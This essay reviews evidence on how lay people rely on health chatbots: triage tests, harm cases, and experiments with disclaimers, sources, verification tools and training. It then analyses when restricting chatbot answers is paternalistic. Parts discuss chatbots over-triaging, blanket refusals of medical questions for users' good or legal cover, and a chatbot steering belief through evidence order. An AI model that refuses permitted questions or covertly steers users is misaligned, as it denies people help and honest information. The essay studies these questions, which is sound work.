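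But this doesn't clear ChatGPT Health, which the team couldn't test because it wasn't available in Australia. In the original test, its written explanations mostly agreed with its letter answers. In one asthma response, for example, it wrote that the attack "doesn't appear immediately life-threatening", which was no better advice than the letter it chose. It might have answered differently in an ordinary conversation, without the test's restrictions.

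The reply also has weaknesses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues report that every model handled ketoacidosis correctly in every trial, but this applies only to the scenarios they wrote. With the original prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for ketoacidosis only nine times out of 16. As they removed the restrictions from those prompts one by one, some models improved and others got worse. They also used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the models they were testing, to judge what the free-text answers recommended.

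The two teams also disagree about how real conversations would compare with the test. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their clear, complete descriptions were a best case, so ordinary users would probably get no better results. Fraile Navarro and colleagues answer that patients describe symptoms badly but chatbots can ask questions, so the results could be better or worse. Research by Bean and Breda and their colleagues supports both points, since users do leave out important symptoms and a chatbot that asks about them does better.

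The original test supports the narrow but serious claim that on a few days in January 2026 one product repeatedly misjudged a worsening asthma attack when it had to answer in a fixed format. The reply shows that such a format can cause failures in other models. Neither team tested what a person would do after reading the answer. According to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, OpenAI responded that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model.

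*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that when chatbots misjudged a case, they tended to overestimate its urgency. GPT-4o and GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies but got fewer than half of the mildest cases right. Unnecessary visits waste patients' time and money and take appointments from others, though for any one patient a missed emergency is usually far worse.

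### Harm and benefit outside the laboratory

*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He read in ChatGPT's answers that bromide could replace chloride, and ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began hallucinating. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, when the top of the normal range is 7.3, and he spent three weeks in hospital.

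The man had studied nutrition at college, which seems to have encouraged him to experiment. His case fits Jones and colleagues' finding that people who rated their own knowledge higher were just as easy to persuade. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots, and none repeated the mistake. Illingworth was more concerned about omissions in their answers, which a lay reader has little chance of noticing.

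In one lawsuit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his death. OpenAI has denied responsibility. The allegations concern how ChatGPT responded to a vulnerable person over months of conversation, which is a different problem from a user failing to spot a wrong medical fact.

Bean and colleagues also cite a story of benefit, a 2023 newspaper report of a child who got a diagnosis through ChatGPT after 17 doctors had failed to explain the child's chronic pain. Neither kind of story shows how often chatbots help or harm people. Newspapers report dramatic successes and poisonings, but not the cases where someone saw a doctor a day earlier or later because of a chatbot.

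For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had asked AI about symptoms, and surveyed 546 more. Interviewees said that AI helped them judge how serious an illness was, prepare questions for the doctor and understand the diagnosis afterwards. Survey respondents who rated the AI's explanations more highly also reported taking a more active part in consultations.

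However, the survey relied on people's own opinions of how well they had judged their illness, and the experiments give little reason to trust those opinions. It also included only people who had seen a health professional in the previous six months. This excluded the people most at risk from bad advice, those who had used a chatbot instead of a doctor throughout that time.

Some uses carry less risk. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, lists several in which chatbots can help, including translating medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for an appointment. In most of these, a doctor can still catch an error before the patient acts on it.

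### Who asks, and what they would do instead

People now commonly ask chatbots about health. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, an American health-policy organisation, in which 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. According to OpenAI's own figures, cited in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026), one in four ChatGPT users asks about health each week, and over 40 million people do so each day.

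*Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. These users tended to be younger and to think well of AI in medicine. Only 12 had cross-checked what they read, though fewer than half (30) had followed it. Both shares were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. The figures are imprecise because the group is small, but they don't suggest that users treat a chatbot as a doctor.

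In the KFF poll, 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was that they hadn't decided whether to see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Nearly one in five were about personal symptoms or conditions, and questions about symptoms and emotional health became more common in the evening and at night, when most doctors' surgeries are closed. GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026) describes a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that attributes growing use more to poor access to care than to a liking for the technology.

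Someone with a worrying symptom at midnight who doesn't ask a chatbot will usually try a search engine, a relative, a telephone advice line or the emergency department, or wait until morning. The Oxford control group is a fair guide to how people do when they search online or wait, and its members chose the wrong course of action more than half the time, as did the chatbot users. Users of even the 2024 models would have done better if they had received and followed the advice those models gave when shown the whole scenario.

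Good advice may not help someone who can't act on it. In the ChatGPT Health test, telling the chatbot that the patient had trouble getting care did not reliably change its recommendation. "See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" may be correct, but someone who can't pay for an appointment or get one for three weeks needs to know what to do in the meantime and which signs would justify going to hospital.

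For people who could have seen a doctor, chatbots should be compared with a consultation. Breda and colleagues cite research in which rises in online searches for symptoms predicted falls in outpatient visits for the same complaints. If chatbots have a similar effect, some users are replacing a consultation rather than a web search, and the Oxford control group is too low a standard for them. The Huazhong researchers had 33 experienced doctors judge the same 48 cases as lay people using DeepSeek, so their results should show how far the lay people's judgement falls short of a doctor's.

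## Whether warnings, sources and training improve reliance

If a warning under the chat window or a short course could teach people to spot a chatbot's errors, there would be much less reason to limit what chatbots tell them. Such a remedy works if it reduces how often people follow wrong answers by more than it reduces how often they follow right ones. A fall in overreliance alone is weak evidence that it works, because anything that puts people off chatbots will reduce overreliance.

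A remedy can pass this test and still cost more than it saves, because a good chatbot's right answers far outnumber its wrong ones.

### Disclaimers

A disclaimer is meant to remind people, as they read an answer, that it may be wrong. Disclaimers are easy to add, yet they have nearly disappeared from models' answers to medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common health questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted the answers that included a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers. Across all years, answers about drug safety and interactions, the kind of question the woman with the bad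 back asked, included a disclaimer only 2.5% of the time.

The team tested only one model from 2022 and didn't count advice to see a doctor. They also reached the models through developer interfaces, which would not show a standing notice in an app. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* quotes the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who suspects that companies dropped disclaimers to increase trust and use. Sharma and colleagues found that models that read medical images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, so companies may also have thought disclaimers less necessary.

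The loss of disclaimers matters only if they worked. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real quarrel of their own. The chatbot was instructed to take their side. Some people saw no banner above the chat. The others saw one of three banners: the first stated that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

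The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two specific warnings reduced trust in the chatbot slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 of a standard deviation, but didn't reliably change how right people thought they had been or whether they meant to make amends. The results don't rule out an effect of up to about 0.2 standard deviations on people's belief that they were right. Flattery about a quarrel may also be harder to discount than a wrong fact. Because the chatbot always took the participant's side, the experiment can't show how warnings affect reliance on good advice.

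In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested both good and bad advice. They asked 400 people to answer two hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. One group saw the advice unaltered. A second group also saw a reminder to verify it, a third saw the model's least certain words highlighted, and a fourth saw only the reasoning and had to work out the final answer from it.

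The table covers the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last column shows the discrimination score used earlier, where guessing would score 0.5.

| | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.55 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.64 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.57 |
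| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.61 |

All three remedies reduced reliance on bad advice, but only the reminder reliably improved the ratio of good to bad advice that people followed. That is a surprisingly good result for a one-sentence reminder, and it may not hold up. Each percentage is based on fewer than 100 decisions on average, the team made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and the reminder did not reliably improve the ratio on the bean jars. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) cites another experiment in which disclaimers about a chatbot's limits did not change people's trust.

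### Stated uncertainty and factuality indicators

A disclaimer that appears on every answer can't help users tell which answers are more reliable. Stated uncertainty is meant to help by indicating how confident the model is in a particular answer. Steyvers and his team found that readers respond to phrases such as "I am not sure", but these phrases are only as reliable as the model's confidence estimates.

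Phrases of this kind might also prompt people to check. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park found that people opened the cited source 70% of the time when the answer included "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it didn't. Only six people took part, so the result is little more than a reason to run a proper experiment.

*When Should I Trust This?* describes a far larger test of factuality indicators, which are labels that show how confident the system is or where its information came from. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one question and answer about gardening, physics or medicine, with one of five kinds of indicator or none. Half of the answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, that was five times too high.

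Participants had to look at the conversation for at least 30 seconds, yet they rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones (3.63 out of 5, compared with 3.78). Confidence labels made little difference to the average rating, which was 3.77 with a high-confidence label and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. There was no sign that the effect depended on whether the answer was right. The experimenters assigned the labels at random, so a real system would do better if it attached low-confidence labels mostly to wrong answers.

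The confidence indicators stopped affecting trust once participants learned whether the answer was right. This isn't a failure, because people don't need a confidence indicator for an answer they know is wrong. A more serious limitation is that the experiment measured participants' opinions, not whether they would have acted on the answer.

In interviews for the same project, eight users gave conflicting accounts of what a confidence score meant. Some thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to, even though the score was meant to encourage checking.

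One interviewee wanted the chatbot to mark the parts of an answer that needed checking. This is sensible, since an answer can be right about side effects and wrong about the dose. Bo and colleagues tried something similar by highlighting uncertain words, but people then followed less of both the good and the bad advice, and rated the advice as less helpful. On the logic questions, the drop for good advice could be due to chance. Highlighting may work poorly partly because it can mark uncertainty about which word to use rather than about the fact. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that highlighting within the text had no significant effect on overreliance.

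Highlighting each claim according to whether it is true may work better. *When Should I Trust This?* cites an experiment by Do and colleagues in which this kind of highlighting made answers easier to check, though it also raised people's trust. It requires a system that can judge individual claims reliably, because highlights from an unreliable one would mislead people about which parts to check.

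### Explanations and sources

An explanation is meant to let readers judge a chatbot's reasoning, and a source lets them compare its answer with something it didn't write. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested both with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An imaginary chatbot answered half of them correctly, and its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

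| Answer came with | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People followed wrong answers so often partly because the team had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but not reliably so. In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning also increased reliance on wrong suggestions. A chatbot's explanation is an argument for the answer it gave, so a reader who doesn't know the subject will usually find it convincing whether or not the answer is right.

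Sources pass the test because people followed more right answers and fewer wrong ones with them. But chatbots almost always explain their answers, so comparing the second and fourth rows is more realistic. Adding links to an explained answer reduced reliance on wrong answers by about six points and increased reliance on right ones by about two. People still followed more than three quarters of the wrong answers.

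One reason for the small effect is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and ignored them. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they worked. People who opened a source still followed the wrong answer in 63% of cases.

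These were also better sources than many users get. The team found that all of them were real and relevant, whereas Sohn and colleagues cite evidence that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations don't support its answers. A user who sees a link and doesn't open it may take a bad citation as proof. Degachi and colleagues tried to increase clicking by changing the chatbot's persona, and found that the persona affected how often people used the source pages. The study had only 57 participants, so the finding needs a larger test.

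Kim and colleagues also found that three of their 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, put the share at about half. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The two kinds of explanation came from different questions, which may account for some of the gap. A chatbot could perhaps point out its own contradictions, but this wouldn't help with wrong answers whose explanations are consistent.

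### Verification tools

A verification tool looks up claims for the user, which should help people who would never open a source. McVerry (2026) describes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* how Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested one with 477 people who thought they were trying a new health assistant. The assistant always gave false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. Some participants also saw a small warning icon, a button they could click to check the claim, or a button they had to click before continuing.

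The conversational style made false claims seem more credible, even the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. The warning icon alone did not counter this. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, which nearly half of those given the choice did. These people may have been more suspicious to begin with, but the result fits what Kim and colleagues found for sources.

Because the assistant was never right, the experiment can't show whether the tool would also have made people doubt correct answers. It also doesn't show how well the tool would work on claims that are hard to verify. A company with a tool that reliably caught its chatbot's errors could run it before showing the answer, so users wouldn't need to click anything.

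People who can check a chatbot's answers don't always check them well. In *The Decision to Verify*, 87% of participants used at least one checking tool, yet overreliance persisted. People who trusted the chatbot most tended to check its answers by asking it again.

### Making people slow down

Friction is meant to interrupt the habit of accepting whatever appears on the screen. Bo and colleagues tested one form of friction, leaving out the final answer. In the bean-jar task, this reduced the share of people who moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%, and towards bad advice from 85% to 57%. The two falls are nearly equal, so people had mostly become less willing to use advice, whether it was good or bad. If nine pieces of advice in ten were good, people would lose almost eight good ones for each bad one they avoided.

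Having people answer first is more promising in principle, because it gives them something to compare with the chatbot's answer. In their review, Raees and Papangelis count prompting people to think first among the few interventions that help. Bo and colleagues had everyone answer first, so their experiment can't show how much difference it made. But it clearly isn't enough, since people given plain advice still followed 56% of the bad advice on the logic questions. Jones and colleagues' participants also answered first, and their assistants still persuaded many of them to abandon right answers. Answering first also helps little when people have no idea of the answer, as when someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe with her tablet.

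A forced wait is supposed to give people time to think, but its effect is hard to isolate in two studies that used one. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) made people wait 15 seconds before deciding so that they would read an explanation, which may itself affect reliance. *When Should I Trust This?* made everyone wait 30 seconds, so it can't show what waiting adds. Time to think is unlikely to help much when the reader lacks the knowledge to judge the answer.

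### Teaching people about AI

Training aims to teach people which errors to expect and when to check. In Skitka's experiment, students who had learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, which gives some reason for hope. But those students had accurate gauges in front of them, so they could check the instructions at a glance.

There is less evidence that courses about chatbots improve reliance. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned how language models work by acting as one, while 133 others had a different session that also covered AI's limitations. The first group rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards (55.2 compared with 51.4). Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups (0.43 and 0.37 points). Neither measure shows whether anyone became better at spotting wrong answers.

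Puppart and Aru measured reliance directly in an experiment cited by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, and found that a short AI literacy course did not reduce students' overreliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations. A little knowledge may even give people a false sense that they understand the system. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence for training educators about AI comes mostly from self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews, which reveal little about what people do afterwards.

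Some courses teach people to question the chatbot, for example by asking why its answer might be wrong. Kim and colleagues tried this in a smaller study, in which 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then answered them again using suggested follow-up prompts. The participants changed their final answer in only three of 47 cases, each time from wrong to right. Most of their first answers were already right, but they corrected only a minority of the wrong ones.

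### Remedies in daily use

Almost all these results come from single sessions on tasks that researchers chose. One exception comes from a classroom, where a disclaimer that Bo and colleagues cite reduced students' reliance on wrong guidance. Another is *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 frequent users ran a browser extension for two weeks. The extension sends each reply from ChatGPT or Claude to another model, usually from a different company, and flags problems such as possibly made-up claims, overconfidence and flattery. The flags were hidden in the first week and visible in the second.

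All but one participant said the tool made them more aware of possible harms, but their messages changed little. They asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of hidden flags and 10.8% of visible ones, a difference that chance could explain. Some may have checked elsewhere, which the message logs wouldn't show. Nineteen said the tool had led them to verify information with other sources, but when asked each week how often they checked, participants as a group reported checking somewhat less in the week with visible flags.

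The tool flagged 44% of replies in the second week, which may have made the flags easy to ignore. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and a tool flags 60% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. Of every 100 answers, the tool flags 42, and only six of those are wrong. A flagged answer then has a 14% chance of being wrong, compared with 7% for an unflagged one, so a user could reasonably ignore most of the flags.

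Some participants also took the message "No issues detected" as confirmation that a reply was accurate. One said it "makes me trust the information more". Elangovan and colleagues didn't measure which replies were wrong, so they can't tell whether this reassurance or the extra caution had more effect on reliance.

Warnings probably lose their effect over time. Elangovan and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to repeated security warnings, and Bo and colleagues expect the same of a disclaimer that never changes. But none of these experiments tracked reliance for long enough to test this. Two to three weeks after the extension study, 26 of the 45 users said they verified more than they had before it. This is encouraging, but these users had also reported greater awareness during a week in which their messages barely changed, so their later reports may not reflect a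 change in behavior either.

In the table, percentages show how often people followed the chatbot without the remedy and then with it.

| Remedy | Wrong answers | Right answers | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | 56% to 44% on logic questions; no reliable effect on the influence of flattering advice | 66% to 71%, possibly chance | Moderate, with mixed results |
| Stated uncertainty or confidence label | Readers less confident when the label signals doubt | Same | Good for opinions, weak for reliance |
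| Explanation | 78% to 83% | 67% to 78% | Moderate |
| Source links added to an explanation | 83% to 77% | 78% to 80% | Moderate, with unusually good sources |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 56% to 38% on logic questions | 66% to 52%, possibly chance | Weak to moderate |
| Verification button | Less trust among those who click | Not tested | Moderate for wrong answers only |
| Automatic flags | No reliable change in challenges to flagged replies | Not measured | Weak, but from daily use |
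| Final answer left out | 85% to 57% on bean jars | 91% to 67% on bean jars | Moderate |
| Answering first | Probably lower | Unclear | Moderate, mostly from other kinds of AI advice |
| Forced wait | Unclear | Unclear | Very weak |
| Teaching people about AI | No reduction from one short course | Unclear | Weak |

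## What makes a restriction paternalistic

Lay users still follow many wrong chatbot answers even when they get warnings, links and lessons, so companies and governments may consider limiting what chatbots tell the public. Only some of these limits are paternalistic, though critics may call any of them that. Two companies might have their chatbots refuse the same question about a poison in the same words, one because the answer could help a murderer and the other because the user might swallow the poison. Only the second refusal is paternalistic, because it is for the user's own good, and it needs a different defence from the first.

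### Dworkin's conditions

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes that X acts paternalistically towards Y, by doing something or by omitting to do it, when three conditions hold:

- the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
- Y has not consented to it;
- X's only reason is a belief that it will make Y better off, keep Y from becoming worse off, or otherwise serve Y's interests, values or good.

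Suppose a company makes its chatbot decline all questions about combining medicines, solely because it thinks users will act on wrong answers. The woman who asked about ibuprofen gets no answer. The company did this for her sake and without her agreement, but it is less clear that it interfered with her liberty, which Dworkin considers the trickiest condition. His clear cases include threats of force, lies, and withholding information that a person has a right to have, and it is debatable whether anyone has a right to a chatbot's answer.

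A restriction meets the consent condition if the person has not consented to it, even if she does not object. For example, if a chatbot leaves the dose out of an answer and the user never notices, she has neither agreed nor objected, so the condition is met.

A restriction can meet all three conditions and still be a good idea. Begon points out in *Recent Work on Paternalism* that many people who resent interference for their own good also think the state should forbid the sale of heroin and make them wear seatbelts. "Paternalistic" is most useful as a description of the reason for a restriction, and whether the restriction has merit is a separate question.

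### Quong's negative judgement

On Jonathan Quong's rival definition, which Begon quotes, A acts paternalistically towards B when A tries to promote B's good in a decision B faces, and does so because A doubts B's ability to handle that decision well even with the relevant information. A may doubt B's reasoning, willpower or control of emotions. A's act can be paternalistic without limiting B's liberty.

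The two definitions classify a case from John Stuart Mill differently. A man is about to walk onto a rotten bridge, and a passer-by who doesn't speak his language holds him back. Few would object to this, but it is paternalistic on Dworkin's conditions because the passer-by interferes without the man's consent and for his good. It isn't paternalistic on Quong's definition, because the man is blamelessly unaware that the bridge is rotten and the passer-by doesn't think the man is bad at running his life.

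A chatbot company could be in the passer-by's position. For example, an update might make its chatbot recommend ten times the correct dose of one drug, and the company might block all questions about that drug until it can fix the fault. No user could have known about the fault, so the block doesn't imply a low opinion of users.

Other blocks are harder to classify on Quong's definition, because lay users fail for different reasons. If the woman can't find out how often a chatbot is wrong about drug interactions, she lacks information through no fault of her own. But people also skip checks they could easily make. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on sources, most participants never opened a link. A company that blocks answers because it expects users not to bother checking them is judging their reasoning or willpower, which is paternalistic on Quong's definition. The same block could therefore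 be paternalistic or not, depending on which failure the company was responding to.

*Sex, Love, and Paternalism* (Birks, 2021) notes that Quong's treatment of missing information is unusual. On many other definitions, missing information affects whether paternalism is permissible, not whether an act is paternalistic. Those definitions suit the chatbot question better because they leave open whether users' ignorance justifies restricting their access.

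### Informed choices

Joel Feinberg separated two views of when paternalism is acceptable. Under soft paternalism, others may interfere only when a choice isn't sufficiently informed or voluntary. Arneson's test in *Paternalism* (1998) is whether the person chose the action "in a substantially voluntary way". Under hard paternalism, others may sometimes interfere even with an informed and voluntary choice. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge, a soft paternalist would hold him back until he understands the danger, then let him cross, even if he means to die. A hard paternalist might keep holding him.

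A chatbot could make the same distinction. It might withhold dosage information until the user showed that she knew the answer could be wrong and what a wrong dose could do. Soft paternalism could justify that delay, but if the chatbot still refused afterward for her own good, only hard paternalism could justify the refusal.

Voluntariness is a matter of degree. Begon lists Feinberg's requirements, which include knowing the relevant facts, being free of coercion, reasoning soundly, thinking carefully and not being emotionally disturbed. Few decisions meet all of them, and someone asking a chatbot about a lump at two in the morning may fail to meet several. Soft paternalism can therefore apply to many decisions. Begon explains that its defenders use it to justify stopping people long enough to find out whether they are informed. They even use it to justify banning an activity for everyone,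 including informed people, because many others take it up uninformed.

### Means and ends

Paternalists also differ over whether to override people's ends. Dworkin calls someone a weak paternalist if they would interfere only with means likely to defeat the person's own ends, and a strong paternalist if they would also override the ends themselves. A weak paternalist may stop a man from jumping out of a window if he expects to float down, because his mistake is about means. If he jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only a strong paternalist may stop him.

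Most restrictions on medical answers concern means, because the user and the company both want the user to be well. A ban on AI companions would concern ends if its supporters thought that friendship with a machine was not worth having, regardless of how users felt about it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) discusses this problem for AI systems meant to help people flourish, including when such a system may resist a user's stated preferences and who has the standing to define flourishing.

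Some writers also use "soft" and "hard" for this distinction, but the two distinctions don't always match. Suppose a user knows that a chatbot is wrong one time in ten on questions like hers. She wants above all to stay healthy, but she asks it anyway because she can't face phoning a doctor. Blocking the answer for her sake would be hard paternalism because she is informed, but it would interfere only with her means of staying healthy, not with that goal.

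### Limiting some people to protect others

Pure paternalism restricts the same people it protects, as when a public beach closes to swimmers because no lifeguard is on duty. Impure paternalism restricts other people as well. Dworkin's example is a ban on making cigarettes, which limits manufacturers to protect smokers. He still counts it as paternalistic because smokers who have the relevant information consent to the harm. A ban on air pollution is different because the people who breathe the air never consented to the pollution.

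A legal ban on dosing advice would be impure paternalism, because it would limit the company and any nurse who uses the chatbot and could have spotted a wrong dose. It is doubtful, though, that chatbot users meet Dworkin's proviso about information. Smokers can read on the packet what cigarettes do, but chatbot users can rarely tell which answers are likely to be wrong. The less they know about the risk, the more a rule on the company resembles the ban on pollution.

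### Nudges

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend a gentler approach, the nudge. A nudge changes how a choice is presented in a way that predictably affects what people do, but it leaves every option open and doesn't significantly change what the options cost. A school cafeteria nudges its pupils when it puts fruit at eye level. They call their view "libertarian paternalism", and in a 2003 passage quoted in *Let the chips fall* they recommend it to "both private and public institutions".

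Many nudges aren't paternalistic under Dworkin's conditions. A warning on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with a smoker's liberty, and neither does a disclaimer under a chat window. So companies don't need a paternalist justification for most remedies tested in the experiments, such as source links and statements of uncertainty.

Whether a safety feature is a nudge depends on how easily users can avoid it. A cautious mode that is on by default is a nudge if users can turn it off with one click, and a restriction if they can't turn it off at all. If turning it off requires an identity document and a two-day wait, it is much closer to a restriction.

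### Interfering for the sake of true beliefs

Epistemic paternalism aims to improve people's beliefs. In the central case of Alvin Goldman's 1991 paper, a judge keeps evidence from a jury. The judge may expect the jurors to give the evidence the wrong weight, and so think they are more likely to reach the truth without it. *Science communication paternalism and spillovers* uses the same case.

Elizabeth Jackson's *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* compares several definitions of the term. Goldman's covers only withholding evidence so that people are more likely to believe the truth. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's is broader, and covers any interference with a person's inquiry that aims to improve what they know or believe, without consulting them about it. Jackson would replace the lack of consultation with a lack of consent, because someone could consult a person, be refused and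 interfere anyway. She also suggests that the interference must be intentional and significant, since otherwise a neighbour who talks too much about their day might count as paternalistic.

A chatbot could fit this definition if it refuses to discuss a conspiracy theory in case users come to believe it. The order of evidence can change the conclusion people reach, so a chatbot could also fit the definition if it answers fully but presents the evidence in an order its developer chose to steer users towards the truth. Users probably wouldn't notice this ordering, though they would notice a refusal.

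Jackson doubts that anyone often acts from purely epistemic motives. The judge also wants to convict the guilty and free the innocent, and a company that doesn't want the woman to believe something false about ibuprofen is presumably more worried about what she will swallow. When people defend a restriction as protection against false beliefs, it helps to ask whom those beliefs would harm. A false belief about a tablet mainly endangers the person taking it, while a false belief about how an election works can affect everyone who lives with the result.

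### When the reason is not the user's good

If a company withholds a model because it could help people break into computer systems, the decision is not paternalistic, since it is meant to protect the victims of those attacks rather than the model's users. It could still be a bad decision if many harmless users lose a valuable tool or the company has exaggerated the danger.

One rule can also serve several purposes. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) imagines a government that requires chatbots not to give detailed instructions for building weapons, generate dangerous conspiracy theories or encourage self-harm. The ban on weapons instructions protects other people, the ban on encouraging self-harm protects the user, and the ban on conspiracy theories may do both. Pointing to the danger of weapons therefore justifies only the first part of the rule.

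A company whose chatbot refuses medical questions only because the company fears lawsuits isn't being paternalistic. Begon describes a comparable example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. Refusing to help a friend put up shelves because it is inconvenient isn't paternalistic, but refusing because you think your friend should learn carpentry and won't do so without a push is.

Most companies probably have both kinds of reason, and Grill shows in *The Normative Core of Paternalism* that this is a problem for the usual definitions. If an act is paternalistic only when the person's good is the sole reason for it, a company can avoid the label by also citing legal risk. If the person's good has to be the main reason, the definition misses cases where it is a smaller reason but still decides the outcome.

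Suppose refusing medical questions costs a company 10 units in lost business, saves 7 in expected legal costs, and protects users, which the company values at 5. The benefits total 12, so the company refuses. Money is the larger reason, but the company would have answered if it had no concern for users. If the legal savings were 11, it would refuse whether or not it cared about users.

Grill applies the word "paternalistic" to an action paired with a reason, not to the action alone. If a company's chatbot refuses medical questions both for the users' good and to avoid lawsuits, the refusal is paternalistic only when paired with the first reason. Someone who rejects paternalism can set that reason aside and see whether the others are enough to justify the refusal.

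### Deception

Dworkin argues that a lie interferes with something significant in the choices of the person who hears it, so a law against chatbots claiming to be licensed doctors protects users' choices from someone else's interference. Users lose only a false statement under the law. It resembles impure paternalism in limiting companies to protect users, but the cigarette ban counted as paternalistic because informed smokers accept the harm. A user who believes a false claim about a medical licence hasn't knowingly accepted anything.

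Jackson reports that Goldman treats measures against deceptive advertising as epistemic paternalism, because they keep buyers from believing false things. This seems to stretch the term, since the measures restrict the seller's claims and leave buyers free to inquire as they like.

But the argument from deception has limits. If a medical student asks a chatbot to play a doctor so that she can practise a consultation, the chatbot deceives nobody. A ban broad enough to stop her would need another justification.

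### Age

Age limits on children meet Dworkin's conditions, but they are easier to justify than limits on adults. An earlier article by Dworkin, also called *Paternalism*, opens with Mill's statement that nobody may stop a person "of ripe years" from doing as they choose with their own life for their own benefit, a principle that does not cover children. As Dworkin explains Mill's view, anyone who wants to restrict a competent adult for that adult's own good must justify it, but with a child the burden is on those who resist.

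The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Dr. Michael Gentzel Publishes Paper on Chatbots and Child Safety* (2026) summarises a philosophical argument for a strict age limit. Gentzel wants US federal legislation on the age of chatbot users, with civil liability and severe criminal punishments for companies or individuals that break it. Such a law could affect adults, who might have to prove their age or lose access. This would not be paternalism towards adults, because the burden on them would be for the sake of children, but legislators would still have to show that it was fair.

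### Consent in advance

Suppose a woman recovering from an eating disorder tells a chatbot never to count calories for her, even if she asks. When it refuses a month later, it is following her instructions. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) outlines a theory by Jonathan Parry that helps explain why this differs from an ordinary refusal. Parry argues that people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they do over the use of their bodies and property. The woman has exercised that right. If the company ignored her request because it thought facing temptation would benefit her, it would be acting paternalistically. Shiffrin makes a similar point about giving people options they have asked not to have.

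It is less clear what should happen if she changes her mind and demands a calorie count, because Dworkin's conditions don't specify whether her earlier or later wishes take priority. A company could reduce the problem by letting her choose at the start how to cancel the restriction, perhaps with a two-day delay. A refusal during those two days would then follow terms she had set.

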